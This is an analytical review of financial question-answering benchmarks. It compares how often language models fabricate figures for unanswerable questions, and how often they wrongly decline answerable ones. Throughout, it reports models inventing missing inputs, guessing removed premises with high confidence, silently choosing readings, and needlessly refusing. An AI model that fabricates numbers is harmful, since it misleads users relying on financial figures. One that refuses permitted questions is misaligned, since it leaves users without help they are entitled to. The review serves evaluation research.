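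Khatuya and colleagues report a much lower figure than 15.6%. They reviewed 100 of their own system's errors on FinQA and attributed 7% to a faulty gold answer or question, 9% to retrieving the wrong facts, and the rest to faulty logic. The 7% is a share of the errors, not of the dataset. Their system answered 75.3% of the 1,147 test questions correctly, which leaves about 283 errors. If the 100 were typical, around 20 of those errors came from faulty questions or gold answers, or 1.7% of the test set. Because the sample included only seven such cases, the true figure could easily be half or twice that.

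Even the 1.7% figure leaves out a large group of ill-posed questions, those where the system happened to match the gold answer, because the review covered only errors. This system was well placed to match such answers because it learned which worked examples to show GPT-4 from a reward of 1 for matching the gold answer and −1 for missing it. It may therefore have learned the habits of FinQA's annotators as well as the arithmetic.

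The 7% also depends on what the reviewers counted as a bad question. One of the errors they attributed to faulty logic concerns the "variation" in a company's lease obligations, which fell from 148 in 2011 to 124 in 2012. The system answered −24 and the gold answer was 24. In another, the gold answer expressed a difference as a percentage and the system's answer did not. Both look similar to the cost-of-revenue question that Tang and colleagues reworded because it was unclear. By Tang and colleagues' standard, bad questions would have accounted for a larger share of the errors.

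Editing records offer another estimate, but only of faults caught before release. *FinMMDocR* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of questions about long financial documents, built by many of the people who made *FinanceReasoning*. The team drafted 759 questions with the help of two language models, discarded 159 and edited 494 of the remaining 600. The edits corrected the recorded location of the evidence in 451 questions, changed the solution in 80 and reworded 36, with some questions needing more than one kind of edit. The reworded questions are 6% of those kept, but that figure excludes any ill-posed questions among the 159 discards.

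In the same dataset, 57.9% of the questions require an assumption that the question doesn't state. This is realistic, since analysts make such assumptions every day. But a response is marked correct only if its number is within 0.2% of the gold answer. Stating the assumption therefore doesn't change the score, and a response based on a defensible assumption that differs from the annotator's scores nothing.

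The 15.6% figure is the more useful guide for auditing a new dataset because it comes from reading every question, including those a model got right. The share ranges from 9.7% to 30.0% across datasets, so an estimate from one is a poor substitute for sampling another.

### What filters remove

Many developers remove ill-posed questions instead of repairing them. In the FAITH benchmark, Zhang and colleagues require each hidden number to be answerable, have only one correct value, and agree with the tables. A blank such as "revenue increased by ___" could take a percentage or a dollar amount, so the prompt includes a hint about which kind to give. The hint makes the question fair, but it also prevents the benchmark from testing whether the model would have noticed the two readings.

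The filter lets through some numbers that can't be derived from the tables. In the pilot, the three language-model judges unanimously labelled 287 numbers answerable, and the experts disagreed with 11 of those labels, or 3.8%. At that rate, about 90 of the 2,406 numbers in the main benchmark can't be derived from the tables, although each has a gold answer. The judges were far more reliable when all three called a number unanswerable, and the experts agreed with 626 of those 627 labels. Those 626 numbers would take little work to turn into an accurate test of abstention, but Zhang and colleagues tested their models only on the numbers labelled answerable.

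The pipeline that Hayrapetyan and colleagues published in September 2026 filters questions on a much larger scale. They trained a small classifier to flag questions that can't be answered from the information given, such as one that refers to a missing table. The training and test data came from 259,432 questions, which GPT-4.1-mini labelled as having enough context or not. On 5,000 test questions, half of which lacked context, the classifier found 90% of those lacking context (its recall), and 98% of the questions it flagged were correctly flagged (its precision). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.94. Because GPT-4.1-mini produced the labels, these scores measure agreement with that model rather than with an accountant.

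A separate classifier, with an F1 of 0.95, picks out questions whose answers a short program can check, such as calculations and multiple-choice questions. It predicts whether an answer is checkable, not whether the stored answer is right. The question about debt due in 2006 would probably pass because it asks for a single figure.

The missing-context filter removed many questions. The pipeline keeps a question only if the classifier gives it a more than 90% chance of being self-contained, so some of the questions it removes may have enough context.

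| Source of the questions | Before the filter | After the filter | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions from a general reasoning collection | 220,707 | 111,655 | 49% |
| A public set of financial instructions | 68,312 | 20,764 | 70% |
| Questions generated from finance textbooks | 706,699 | 440,183 | 38% |
| Total | 995,718 | 572,602 | 42% |

There is a good case for filtering out questions whose gold answer doesn't follow from the question, because rewarding a model for matching that answer adds noise. Hayrapetyan and colleagues argue that a precise reward on fewer questions is better than a noisy one on more. They trained two small Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning on the questions with checkable answers, and both gained three points on a financial benchmark (from 56 to 59 and from 61 to 64). However, they report no run on unfiltered questions for comparison, so the gain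 can't be attributed to filtering. They also measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether the models became more or less likely to invent a missing figure.

As a result, the model gets no practice at recognising the questions that the filter removed. Real users will still ask them, and the questions will reach the model unless the developer adds a classifier to catch them first.

### Keeping an ill-posed question or removing it

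Suppose a developer trains a model on the original debt question with a numeric-answer reward. The reply "9.562" earns the reward and "the schedule starts in 2007" earns nothing, so training rewards guessing. Deleting the question removes that reward but doesn't teach the model to abstain. Rewriting the question doesn't teach the model to abstain either, because the new version requires a calculation.

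Keeping underspecified questions in a test penalises a model that asks for clarification, while removing them hides the difference between that model and one that guesses. On the original FinanceMath, a model that asked for clarification on all 45 questions that the reviewers later reworded would have scored up to 22.5 points below a model that guessed the annotator's intention correctly every time. On a cleaned dataset, the two models could score the same.

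In a dataset that tests calculation, removing an ill-posed question is clearly better than keeping it with an arbitrary number as its answer. But a developer can also keep the question, change its gold answer to "cannot be determined", and note what is missing. Hayrapetyan and colleagues have released about 1.4 million candidate questions with a self-containment score for each, so anyone can find ill-posed questions by looking at those that scored badly. Many of these refer to a table that isn't there, which is an easy gap to notice. FAITH's rejected numbers are closer to what a user of company accounts will run into, because the model has all the tables but the figure isn't in them.

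The debt question would work best as a pair. The original version has the gold answer "cannot be determined, because the schedule starts in 2007", and a properly rewritten version has the gold answer 9.562. Both use the same table, so a model that always calculates or always declines gets one of them wrong.

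## Testing whether a model notices a missing input

A developer can test a model on pairs like the two debt questions, but a single accuracy figure won't show whether the model noticed the missing input. Answerable and unanswerable questions need separate scores.

### Two rates and an invented test

The fabrication rate is the share of unanswerable questions that a system answers with a number. The false abstention rate is the share of answerable questions that it declines. A system can bring the first rate to zero by always declining and the second to zero by always answering, so a test should report both, along with accuracy on the answerable questions.

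Suppose two systems take an invented test of 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable questions.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right | 72 | 68 |
| Answerable: wrong | 8 | 6 |
| Answerable: declined | 0 | 6 |
| Unanswerable: gave a number | 20 | 5 |
| Unanswerable: declined | 0 | 15 |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 90% | 85% |
| False abstention rate | 0% | 7.5% |
| Fabrication rate | 100% | 25% |
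| Appropriate responses | 72 of 100 | 83 of 100 |

A response is appropriate if it gives the right number for an answerable question or abstains on an unanswerable one. Model A would win by five points on a dataset like FinQA, where every question has a gold number, but model B wins by eleven points on the full test. A user would get 100 numbers from A, of which 28 are wrong or fabricated, and 79 from B, of which 11 are wrong or fabricated.

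The ranking depends on how common unanswerable questions are. If they make up a share p of the total, A's rate of appropriate responses is 0.90(1 − p) and B's is 0.85(1 − p) + 0.75p. The two are equal when p is 6.25%, so A is better only if fewer than one question in sixteen is unanswerable. This measure also counts a wrong number as no worse than a needless abstention. In finance a wrong number is usually worse, because the user can see when a model abstains but can't tell that a number is unsupported. Penalising wrong numbers more heavily would favour B.

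Twenty unanswerable questions are too few to measure reliably how often a system declines. If it declines 15 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 51% to 91%. With 150 out of 200, the interval narrows to roughly 69% to 81%.

Whoever marks the test should count replies such as "63.7%, assuming that operating expenses follow sales" separately, as neither abstentions nor plain fabrications.

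### From an empty upload to a missing passage

A model should find it easy to notice that a whole document is missing. *Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) tests this with FailSafeQA, a benchmark of 220 questions about the annual reports of American companies. In one version of each question, the space for the report in the prompt is empty, as if an upload had failed. In another, the prompt contains an unrelated document. The researchers paired these documents with questions at random and checked by hand that they didn't match. The model should decline to answer in both cases, and preferably explain that the document is missing or is the wrong one.

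Four other versions leave the answer available but make the question harder to answer. Three change the question by adding spelling mistakes, reducing it to a few search terms, or replacing financial terms with a layperson's words. The fourth changes the report by adding errors like those from scanning to up to 10% of its characters.

Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rates each reply from 1 to 6, and 4 or more is acceptable. Three scores come from these ratings:

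- Robustness (R) is the share of questions that a model answers acceptably in all five answerable versions, meaning the original and the four altered ones. One bad reply among the five loses the question.
- Grounding (G) is the share of prompts with an empty or irrelevant document on which the model declines acceptably. The fabrication rate is therefore roughly 1 − G.
- Compliance combines them as 1.25 × R × G / (0.25 × G + R), a weighted average that gives grounding more weight than robustness.

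These are the scores from February 2025 for eight of the 24 models. The two middle columns split the grounding scores by what was wrong with the document.

| Model | Robustness | Declines: irrelevant document | Declines: no document | Grounding | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palmyra-Fin-128k-Instruct | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
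| Gemini 2.0 Flash Exp | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| o3-mini | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| o1 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

OpenAI's o3-mini was the most robust of the 24 models, yet it fabricated information in 41% of the cases where it should have declined. The 41% is the average of its rates with no document (49%) and with the wrong document (33%). It covers only those cases, though a quick reading of the abstract might suggest that it covers all the model's answers.

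Most models did worse with no document than with an irrelevant one. Perhaps an irrelevant document gives the model something to compare the question with, whereas with no document it answers from memory. Models also did worse on requests to write something, such as a blog post, than on plain questions. For example, o3-mini scored 0.27 for grounding on writing requests and 0.63 on questions.

Models trained to reason at length did badly on grounding. DeepSeek made its "distilled" models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on answers generated by R1. All four scored below their ordinary counterparts. The distilled Qwen-32B scored 0.39, about half the 0.79 of Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the models in each pair differ in all their training after the basic stage, but the gap is large for three of the four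 pairs.

Writer, the company that built FailSafeQA, also makes Palmyra-Fin, the model that ranked most compliant. The dataset is public, so anyone can check the result. Palmyra-Fin's lead is thin and depends on how the scores are weighted. If robustness and grounding counted equally, Qwen2.5-32B would score about 0.82 and Palmyra-Fin about 0.81, a tie given the rounding. The judge is also a Qwen model, but it gave its own replies a grounding score of only 0.64, so it doesn't seem to have inflated its own score much.

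Kamble and colleagues point out that ordinary software can detect a failed upload before the model sees the question. An irrelevant document is harder for software to detect, but it is still a much more obvious gap than the one in the question about Apple's Services operating margin, where the filing is the right one and only the split of expenses is missing.

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closer to that case in *K-FinHallu*. They built conversations about Korean financial documents in which an assistant has to answer from ten retrieved passages. To make a question unanswerable, they replaced all ten with passages that resemble the question but lack the evidence. A language model checked whether each replacement answered the question and whether it contained the key evidence, and annotators then reviewed the selection by hand.

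They had GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash reply freely in 404 of these conversations. The published percentages imply that about 352 of them were answerable and 52 were not. On that basis, the two models made opposite mistakes:

| | Declined an answerable question | False abstention rate | Answered an unanswerable question | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 186 | about 53% | 14 | about 27% |
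| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3 | about 1% | 44 | about 85% |

GPT-4o would have ranked far ahead of Gemini on a test with only unanswerable questions, and far behind it on one with only answerable questions. Neither model would be much use in this setting without further work. GPT-5-mini judged the replies, with a keyword search to find the refusals, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain, but marking errors alone are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

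Cho and colleagues also report on a financial chatbot already in use. Human assessors flagged 960 of its 2,265 replies as errors. Experts examined 434 of these closely and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. In 65 of them the chatbot had answered a question when its passages did not support an answer, and in 11 it had declined to answer when they did. If the 434 were typical of the 960, about 6.3% of all the chatbot's replies were answers to unanswerable questions.

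At least 6.3% of the questions must therefore have been unanswerable, and the true share is higher if the chatbot correctly declined some others. That is just above the 6.25% at which system B overtakes system A. The figure comes from one Korean service, and the raw cases are not public, but it suggests that unanswerable questions are common enough in practice to decide which system is better.

### One missing cell, and tables that disagree

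The missing input can be a single table cell. *TabularMath* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) converts school arithmetic problems into tables. In one problem, Judy teaches 5 dance classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15 each. The question is how much she makes in a week, and the answer is (5 × 5 + 8) × 15 × 15 = $7,425. The table also has rows for three other teachers and columns for heart rate and body weight.

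If somebody deletes the number of students in Judy's classes from the table, the question has no answer. The same column still lists 27, 28 and 49 students for the other teachers, so a model could use one of these plausible numbers instead. The same mistake is possible with company accounts when one segment's figure is missing and another segment's is in the next row.

The benchmark contains 500 tables with an essential value missing and 500 with a contradiction. A contradictory version of Judy's table might add a column giving her 40 classes a week when the other columns imply 33. The researchers told the models that tables might contain omissions, then measured how many of the flawed tables each model rejected. The last column below gives accuracy on sound tables, averaged over three levels of difficulty. All the scores are for models from 2025 or earlier.

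| Model | Rejected: missing value | Rejected: contradiction | Accuracy on sound tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 | 82.8% | 68.0% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4 | 80.2% | 21.1% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.0% | 28.2% | 69.9% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 65.6% | 27.6% | 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20.0% | 6.8% | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.6% | 10.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 79.2% | 69.6% | 26.5% |

Qwen2.5 3B, the smallest model here, appears almost as good as DeepSeek v3 at spotting flaws. Tian and colleagues attribute this to small models rejecting most questions, whatever the table. The benchmark's main score for flawed tables doesn't reveal this because it counts only correct rejections. The model's false abstention rate, which measures how often it rejects answerable questions, would have shown it.

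Contradictions were harder to notice than missing values for 15 of the 18 models. GPT-4 rejected four-fifths of the tables with a missing value but only a fifth of those with a contradiction. A likely reason is that a missing value interrupts the calculation but a contradiction doesn't. A model can multiply Judy's classes by her students without checking the conflicting column. In company accounts, the equivalent is a restated figure beside the original, or a total that doesn't match its parts. A system that handles missing figures well may still overlook contradictions, so a test should include them as a separate group.

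### Whether to tell the model to check the table

Tian and colleagues found that warning models about flawed tables reduced every model's accuracy when the tables were sound, though by different amounts. They suggest that a model has to judge whether the problem is solvable before it can plan a solution, and that this takes effort away from solving it.

Whether the warning helps overall again depends on the mix of questions. Suppose it leads a system that never abstained to catch 75% of unanswerable questions. If 20% of questions are unanswerable, the warning adds 15 appropriate responses per hundred questions, and accuracy on the rest could fall by almost 19 percentage points before the gain disappeared. If only 1% are unanswerable, a fall of 0.8 points would cancel the gain. Testing the warning only on flawed tables will therefore overstate its benefit, because such a test can't measure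 lost accuracy on answerable questions.

A developer could also run the check as a separate call and leave the calculation prompt unchanged, which should keep the check from interfering with the arithmetic. False alarms would still prevent some right answers, and every question would need an extra call.

### Questions where guessing counts as correct

The gaps in *RealFin* are harder to see than an empty cell, because its questions read like finished exam questions. Of its 2,020 questions, 1,178 are complete, with English ones in the style of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam and Chinese ones in the style of the accountancy exam. The other 842 are revised versions that lack a premise. For both kinds, all the models had the same instructions to give an answer, a reason, and a confidence score from 0 to 100. The instructions didn't mention missing information or offer a way to decline.

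In the 2026 results, GPT-5.1-mini got 80.59% of the complete English questions right and 89.01% of the revised ones. The score on the revised questions can be this high because, according to the benchmark's appendix, an answer counts as correct if it matches the reference answer kept from the original task, even though the remaining premises no longer imply it. A model that replied "the question does not state the accounting standard" would get no credit.

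One of the printed examples shows the problem. In the original question, the yield on a five-year government bond should fall by 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point), and the task is to choose the true statement about the bond's return. The revised question leaves out the 25, and the task is to choose the most likely size of the fall from 10, 20, 25 and 30. The answer marked correct is 25, the number the annotators removed. GPT-5.1-mini chose it with a confidence of 85, explaining that 10 or 20 would not be enough and 30 would be too much, although nothing in the question supports that.

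A high score on the revised questions may therefore reward a model for guessing the missing premise. Exam banks contain many standard situations, and a model that has read many of them will often guess the standard premise. *RealFin* acknowledges this in its appendix, which warns that accuracy stops being a reliable sign of reasoning once a question is no longer well-posed.

Another possible explanation for the rise is that some revised questions have ordinary answers. One printed example asks which structural feature a partnership needs for "pass-through" taxation, and the stored answer, that only the individual partners pay tax, is just the meaning of the term. Another asks what further information somebody would need to calculate a tax on processed goods. This question is about missing information, but it has a definite answer. If many of the 842 are like these, part of the rise shows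 only that the revised questions are easier. The revised bond question also asks something different from the original, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

The abstract reports consistent drops in performance when key conditions are missing. But in the tables, 13 of the 15 models scored higher on the revised English questions than on the originals, as did 10 of the 14 models tested in Chinese. Most of the drops are in a later version of the test with a "none of the above" option.

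Some of the Chinese results are hard to believe. On the complete questions, the seven models tested through their developers' online services scored between 69% and 81%, while the seven that the researchers ran themselves scored between 3% and 14%. GPT-OSS-120B, a capable general model in the second group, scored 10.53% on the complete questions and 84.57% on the revised ones. *RealFin* describes this as a conceptual weakness. A fault in how those models' answers were formatted or marked seems more likely, because removing a premise wouldn't raise the score of a model that knew so little accounting.

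Even the apparent exception, GPT-5.1-mini, is doubtful. Its overall Chinese score falls from 80.81% to 68.45%, but the breakdown by topic shows it improving in all five topics. Its topic scores on the complete questions, weighted by the number of questions in each topic, also average about 59% rather than 80.81%. These inconsistencies make the Chinese scores poor evidence for any claim about language, including *RealFin*'s suggestion that Chinese wording hides missing conditions better than English.

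### Choosing "none of the above" and naming the gap

The more informative version of the test replaces the stored answer to each revised question with "none of the above". Guessing the missing premise no longer works, because the option it leads to is gone. On the bond question, the choices become 10, 20, 30 and "none of the above". GPT-5.1-mini replied that it couldn't answer the question, then chose 20.

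Across the English questions, its score fell from 89.01% to 68.23%, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 86.34% to 56.87%. These drops are the benchmark's best evidence that models had been filling in the missing premise, since a model that had noticed the gap would have had no reason to pick another number. The GPT-5.2 series fell much less, from 79.23% to 73.21%.

Choosing "none of the above" still doesn't prove that a model noticed the missing input. It is the right answer to every question in this version, so a model that always picked the last option would score 100%. The complete questions don't have that option, so the test can't measure how often a model would choose it wrongly.

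*RealFin* partly makes up for this by also checking the explanations. For eight models, it reports how often the model chose "none of the above" and how often its explanation identified the specific premise that was missing. The English results, on 367 questions, include these six models:

| Model | Chose "none of the above" | Named what was missing | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
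| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.1% | 20.7% | 95.7 |
| DianJin-R1-32B | 88.3% | 29.2% | 93.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.6% | 12.3% | 90.7 |
| XuanYuan3-70B | 84.7% | 8.4% | 92.9 |
| Fin-R1-7B | 84.5% | 42.5% | 93.8 |
| CFGPT2-7B | 75.2% | 8.5% | 82.6 |

Fin-R1 is unexceptional in this group at choosing the right option, but it is clearly the best at naming the missing premise, although it is one of the smallest models and its training rewarded only matching a stored answer and following the required format. Still, it named the missing premise only about half as often as it declined to answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, the ratio was less than a quarter. In Chinese, GPT-OSS-120B chose the right option 84.6% of the time but named the missing premise only 1.1% of the time.

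Requiring a model to name the missing input also makes the test harder to pass by luck. A developer can apply the same check to free-form answers by giving an abstention full credit only if it names the missing input.

XuanYuan3-70B explained its choice correctly on fewer than one question in ten, yet its average reported confidence was 92.9. A system that abstained only when the model's reported confidence was low would rarely have abstained on these questions.

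Three models (both GPT-OSS models and DianJin-R1) have the same scores, to two decimal places, on the "none of the above" version as on the revised questions, in both languages. Two different tests are very unlikely to produce identical scores by chance, so one set of results may have been copied in place of the other. These models' scores of 86.6% to 89.1% should carry little weight until somebody repeats the test. Fin-R1's two English scores differ, at 83.65% on the revised questions and 84.5% with "none of the above" added.

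Fin-R1's success on the tax questions may also be less impressive than it appears. In the example about the tax on processed goods, the information needed is whether the processor has a selling price for similar goods. Once "none of the above" replaces that option, a model that knows the price is needed will say so and reject the remaining options. If those tax questions were of this kind, Fin-R1 was answering the question as asked, which takes knowledge of tax but not much willingness to abstain.

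GPT-5.1-mini and the GPT-5.2 series are the newest models tested in these benchmarks, and newer models had replaced both by autumn 2026. The scores show that earlier models often failed to notice missing inputs, but current models would need to be tested separately. FailSafeQA's data and judging prompts are public, so running a current model on it would be a quick first check. Questions about the developer's own filings could then test whether the model notices subtler gaps.

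### Judges that mark good abstentions as errors

Developers often use another language model to grade free-form answers. *K-FinHallu* mainly tests how well models do this. Each model reads a conversation, the retrieved passages and a reply, and classifies the reply as a faithful answer, a hallucination, a justified refusal or a false refusal. The test set has 808 conversations, and the researchers introduced a fault into half of them.

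| Model as judge | Recognised false refusals | Recognised justified refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 80.8% | 53.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 76.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.6% | 65.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 94.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the task | 65.4% | 84.6% |

GPT-5 did well overall, but it recognised barely a third of the justified refusals. Cho and colleagues conclude that the stronger models treat a refusal as a bad sign even when it is justified. Llama-3.3-70B made the opposite mistake and never recognised a false refusal. There were only about 50 replies of each kind, so small differences between models mean little.

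A judge like this could reverse the result of the invented test. System B correctly declined 15 questions, but a judge with GPT-5's rates would accept only about 5 of those abstentions. In a simpler version of the task, where the judge decided only whether a reply was hallucinated, GPT-5 also accepted about 18% of the answers to unanswerable questions. At that rate, it would accept about 4 of A's 20 fabricated numbers and 1 of B's 5. If it marked everything else correctly, it would credit A with about 76 appropriate responses and B with about 74, although the true scores are 72 and 83.

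The judges in *K-FinHallu* had to determine for themselves whether the passages contained an answer. A developer who wrote the test already knows this and can tell the judge, which then has the much easier task of checking whether the reply abstains and whether it names the missing input. FailSafeQA similarly gave its judge a reference solution, the relevant citations and criteria for rating a refusal.

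Training can improve a judge as well. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,624 conversations. Each included a short rationale that first states whether the passages contain the evidence and then assesses the reply. The trained model classified 89.6% of the test conversations correctly, compared with 85.5% for GPT-5. When trained on the same data without the rationales, it recognised only 17.3% of false refusals, so most of its ability to distinguish the two kinds of refusal came from learning to check answerability first.

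PHANTOM, an English-language benchmark from 2025, also has models judge responses instead of answering questions. It uses long financial documents and, according to Cho and colleagues, focuses on whether a response is strictly based on them. A good score on either benchmark would be a reason to trust a model to check another system's answers, but a developer has to test separately whether the model declines when it is the one answering.

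## Testing whether a model chooses a reading without saying so

An unstated choice of reading is harder to detect than a fabricated number because the figure in the reply is real and easy to trace. To test for it, a developer needs questions with a computed answer for every reading, so that they can tell from the number in a reply which reading the model used.

Yadav and colleagues built such a test from Indian mutual funds, where prices are public and regulations define each variant of a fund. Their three studies look for four kinds of failure:

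- A mislabel puts the wrong name on a real figure, such as calling the rise in a group of funds' assets its net inflow.
- A silent reading here might be the return on a single investment, given to somebody who pays in every month.
- Headline prioritisation means that the reply shows and labels both figures, but the layout of the data determines which one comes first.
- An omitted condition is a decisive fact or current rule that the reply ignores, such as the tax withheld from an investor who lives abroad.

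Headline prioritisation is the mildest of the four failures because the user can see both figures. The studies score the four differently, so their results can't be combined into one failure rate.

### A field called "growth"

The first study used 22 questions, each in one precise and two vague wordings. In one version, a lookup tool returned a single record whose field name didn't make clear what its figure measured. In another, the tool returned every candidate figure, each clearly labelled. The main models were GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B.

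For 14 of the questions, the single record held a figure other than the one the user wanted. On these questions, the three models gave 96 wrong answers out of 126 with the single record, compared with 7 out of 126 with the labelled records. With the single record, a good reply would have pointed out the problem or asked what the figure measured. Across all 162 single-record answers, including those where the figure was the right one, the models asked the user a question only once.

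One question asked for the net inflow into equity funds, which is the money investors put in minus the money they took out. The tool returned a record for "Equity" with a field called "growth" and the value 84,955. GPT-4.1 gave the net inflow as Rs. 84,955 crore (a crore is 10 million). That figure was the month's change in the funds' assets, which also includes rises and falls in the value of what the funds hold. It was 2.9 times the correct net inflow of Rs. 29,329 crore.

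Most of the study's figures for individual funds are illustrative, but this net inflow is real. It matches the August figure of Rs. 29,328.62 crore in Outlook Money's *Amfi Data August 2026* (2026).

The two measures can have opposite signs. The Indian fund industry's association, AMFI (2026), reported in its note for July 2026 that the assets of large-cap funds rose by Rs. 7,969 crore while investors withdrew a net Rs. 1,322 crore. A model that made the same mistake with those figures would report a large inflow in a month when investors made net withdrawals. The note also uses "growth" in the name of a fund category, "growth/equity oriented schemes", so a field named "growth" could easily confuse a person too.

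Mislabelling also reversed a conclusion in the earlier example, where funds beat an index only if its dividends are left out. The only record gave the index's return without dividends. All nine answers concluded that the funds had beaten the index, and three of them described the figure as the return with dividends.

The gap between 7 and 96 errors overstates the effect of clear labels alone, because the labelled records also contained the right figure and the single record didn't. To separate the two effects, Yadav and colleagues kept the single record but renamed its fields accurately and tested three small models. On precisely worded questions, mislabels fell from 42 to 10 out of 54 where the record concerned a different company, fund, plan or method. They barely changed (59 to 57 out of 72) where the record held a measure similar to the one requested. On the net inflow question they rose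 from 6 to 9 out of 9, even though the figure was now labelled as a change in assets. The overall effect was statistically uncertain, but the difference between these cases suggests that accurate field names won't prevent a model from confusing two similar measures.

Rewriting the question to name the field it needed also left the number of wrong answers almost unchanged, at 131 out of 558 before and 130 after. Removing the prompt's instruction to use any data provided, a possible explanation for the models' behaviour, didn't reduce mislabels.

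The three main models were fairly old, so the researchers repeated the single-record test on five more. Each of the five answered every question three times.

| Model | Mislabels on precise wording (of 42) | Wrong answers (of 126) | Flagged the gap or asked (of 126) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three original models together | 26 | 96 | 18 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 38 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27 | 99 | 12 |
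| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 109 | 12 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 35 | 113 | 4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 32 | 106 | 16 |

GPT-6.1 Sol did much better than the rest but was still wrong 30% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash, also a current model, did no better than the older ones, so a developer can't assume that an upgrade will fix the problem.

A language model, Claude, marked all these answers against a fixed codebook. A finance-trained colleague of the researchers re-marked 50 of them blind and nearly always agreed with Claude on whether an answer was wrong (kappa 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The division between mislabels and silent readings is less certain. A model from another family changed 10 of 15 silent readings to mislabels, while the human marker changed none. The codebook also counts an answer as wrong if it correctly names what the figure measures but doesn't mention the alternative,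 so the error counts are somewhat high by the study's own definition.

### The right figure in the wrong year

Models also sometimes attach the wrong year to a figure. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 7,500 questions about the filings of 43 companies. A third of the questions track one company over several years. In one of these, about where a company's revenue came from, the correct figures were 70% for 2022 and 65% for 2023. The model gave both figures but swapped the years, which turned a fall of five percentage points into a rise.

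This is a mislabel, not an unstated choice of reading, because 65% for 2022 is wrong under any reading. A program that only looked for each number in the filings would accept both figures. To catch the error, it would have to check each number together with its year.

On multi-year questions, 5.03% of the errors were wrong periods and 8.43% were invented trends, both higher shares than on the benchmark's other two kinds of question. These percentages appear to be of all the errors that three language-model judges identified, not of all answers. Misunderstanding the question was more common, at 35.38%, and often meant summarising each year separately when the question was about a trend.

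The models had the correct passages for this test, yet the best, GPT-5 with web search, answered only 43.5% of the multi-year questions fully correctly. Human experts answered 85.9% correctly. Fin-R1, the small financial model that did well at naming missing premises, scored highest on single-passage questions (57.5%) but scored only 9.7% on multi-year ones. Replies that were accurate but incomplete didn't count as correct.

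When a system retrieves its own passages, it can pick ones from the wrong year before the model starts to answer. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, a keyword search found evidence from the right year 94.3% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a search by similarity of meaning. A company's reports repeat much of their wording from year to year, so similar passages from other years can outrank the right one. A developer who sees period errors should check the dates of the retrieved passages before trying to improve the model.

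Some of the benchmark's questions are ambiguous about the year. One asks how Agilysys, a software company, changed its products from 2019 to 2020, but the source passages come from annual reports filed in May 2020 and May 2021, which a reader could reasonably call the 2020 and 2021 reports. Some of the period errors may therefore come from defensible readings of the year, though the experts' high score suggests such cases are a minority.

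### Two correct returns for one fund

In the second study by Yadav and colleagues, eleven current models answered questions about ten real funds. The models had every figure they needed, clearly labelled. Some questions asked for a three-year return without saying whether the user held the Direct plan or the Regular plan, which has higher fees. Others came from an investor who had been "investing since 2021" but didn't say whether they had paid in once or every month. The control versions included the plan or the payment pattern.

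The models could usually do the calculations. On the control questions, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were always right, and most of the other models were right 75% to 99% of the time.

On the open questions, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol named the open choice in every answer that counted. However, these two models also classified all the models' answers, including their own, and an answer counted only if they agreed about it. If every answer of theirs that they disagreed about had silently chosen a reading, the rates could be as high as 10% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 30% for GPT-6.1 Sol. That is unlikely, because a third model that was not being tested reread all 160 of their answers to the open questions and found none that silently chose a reading.

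Across the eleven models, 149 of 713 answers were silent readings, about one in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7, Qwen3.5-122B, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick produced 140 of them. GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced the other nine.

In all 81 answers where a model chose a payment pattern without saying so, it assumed a single investment. "Investing since 2021" suggests repeated investments, if anything. For the HDFC fund in the earlier example, assuming a single investment would overstate a monthly investor's annual return over five years by about two percentage points.

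When models showed both plans, they listed the one in the table's first column first in 130 of 145 answers. The researchers also swapped the columns and compared each model's two answers to the same question. The leading figure changed with the columns in 61 of 84 pairs. A model that always led with the same plan would never have switched, and one that chose at random would have followed the columns in about a quarter of the pairs.

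The study didn't test whether users pay more attention to the first figure. But for Grok 4.7, the order seems to have affected more than presentation. Nothing in the data made either plan standard, yet the model called the Regular plan "the standard plan" in 8 of the 10 answers where that plan came first in the table, and never when it came second.

### Facts about the investor

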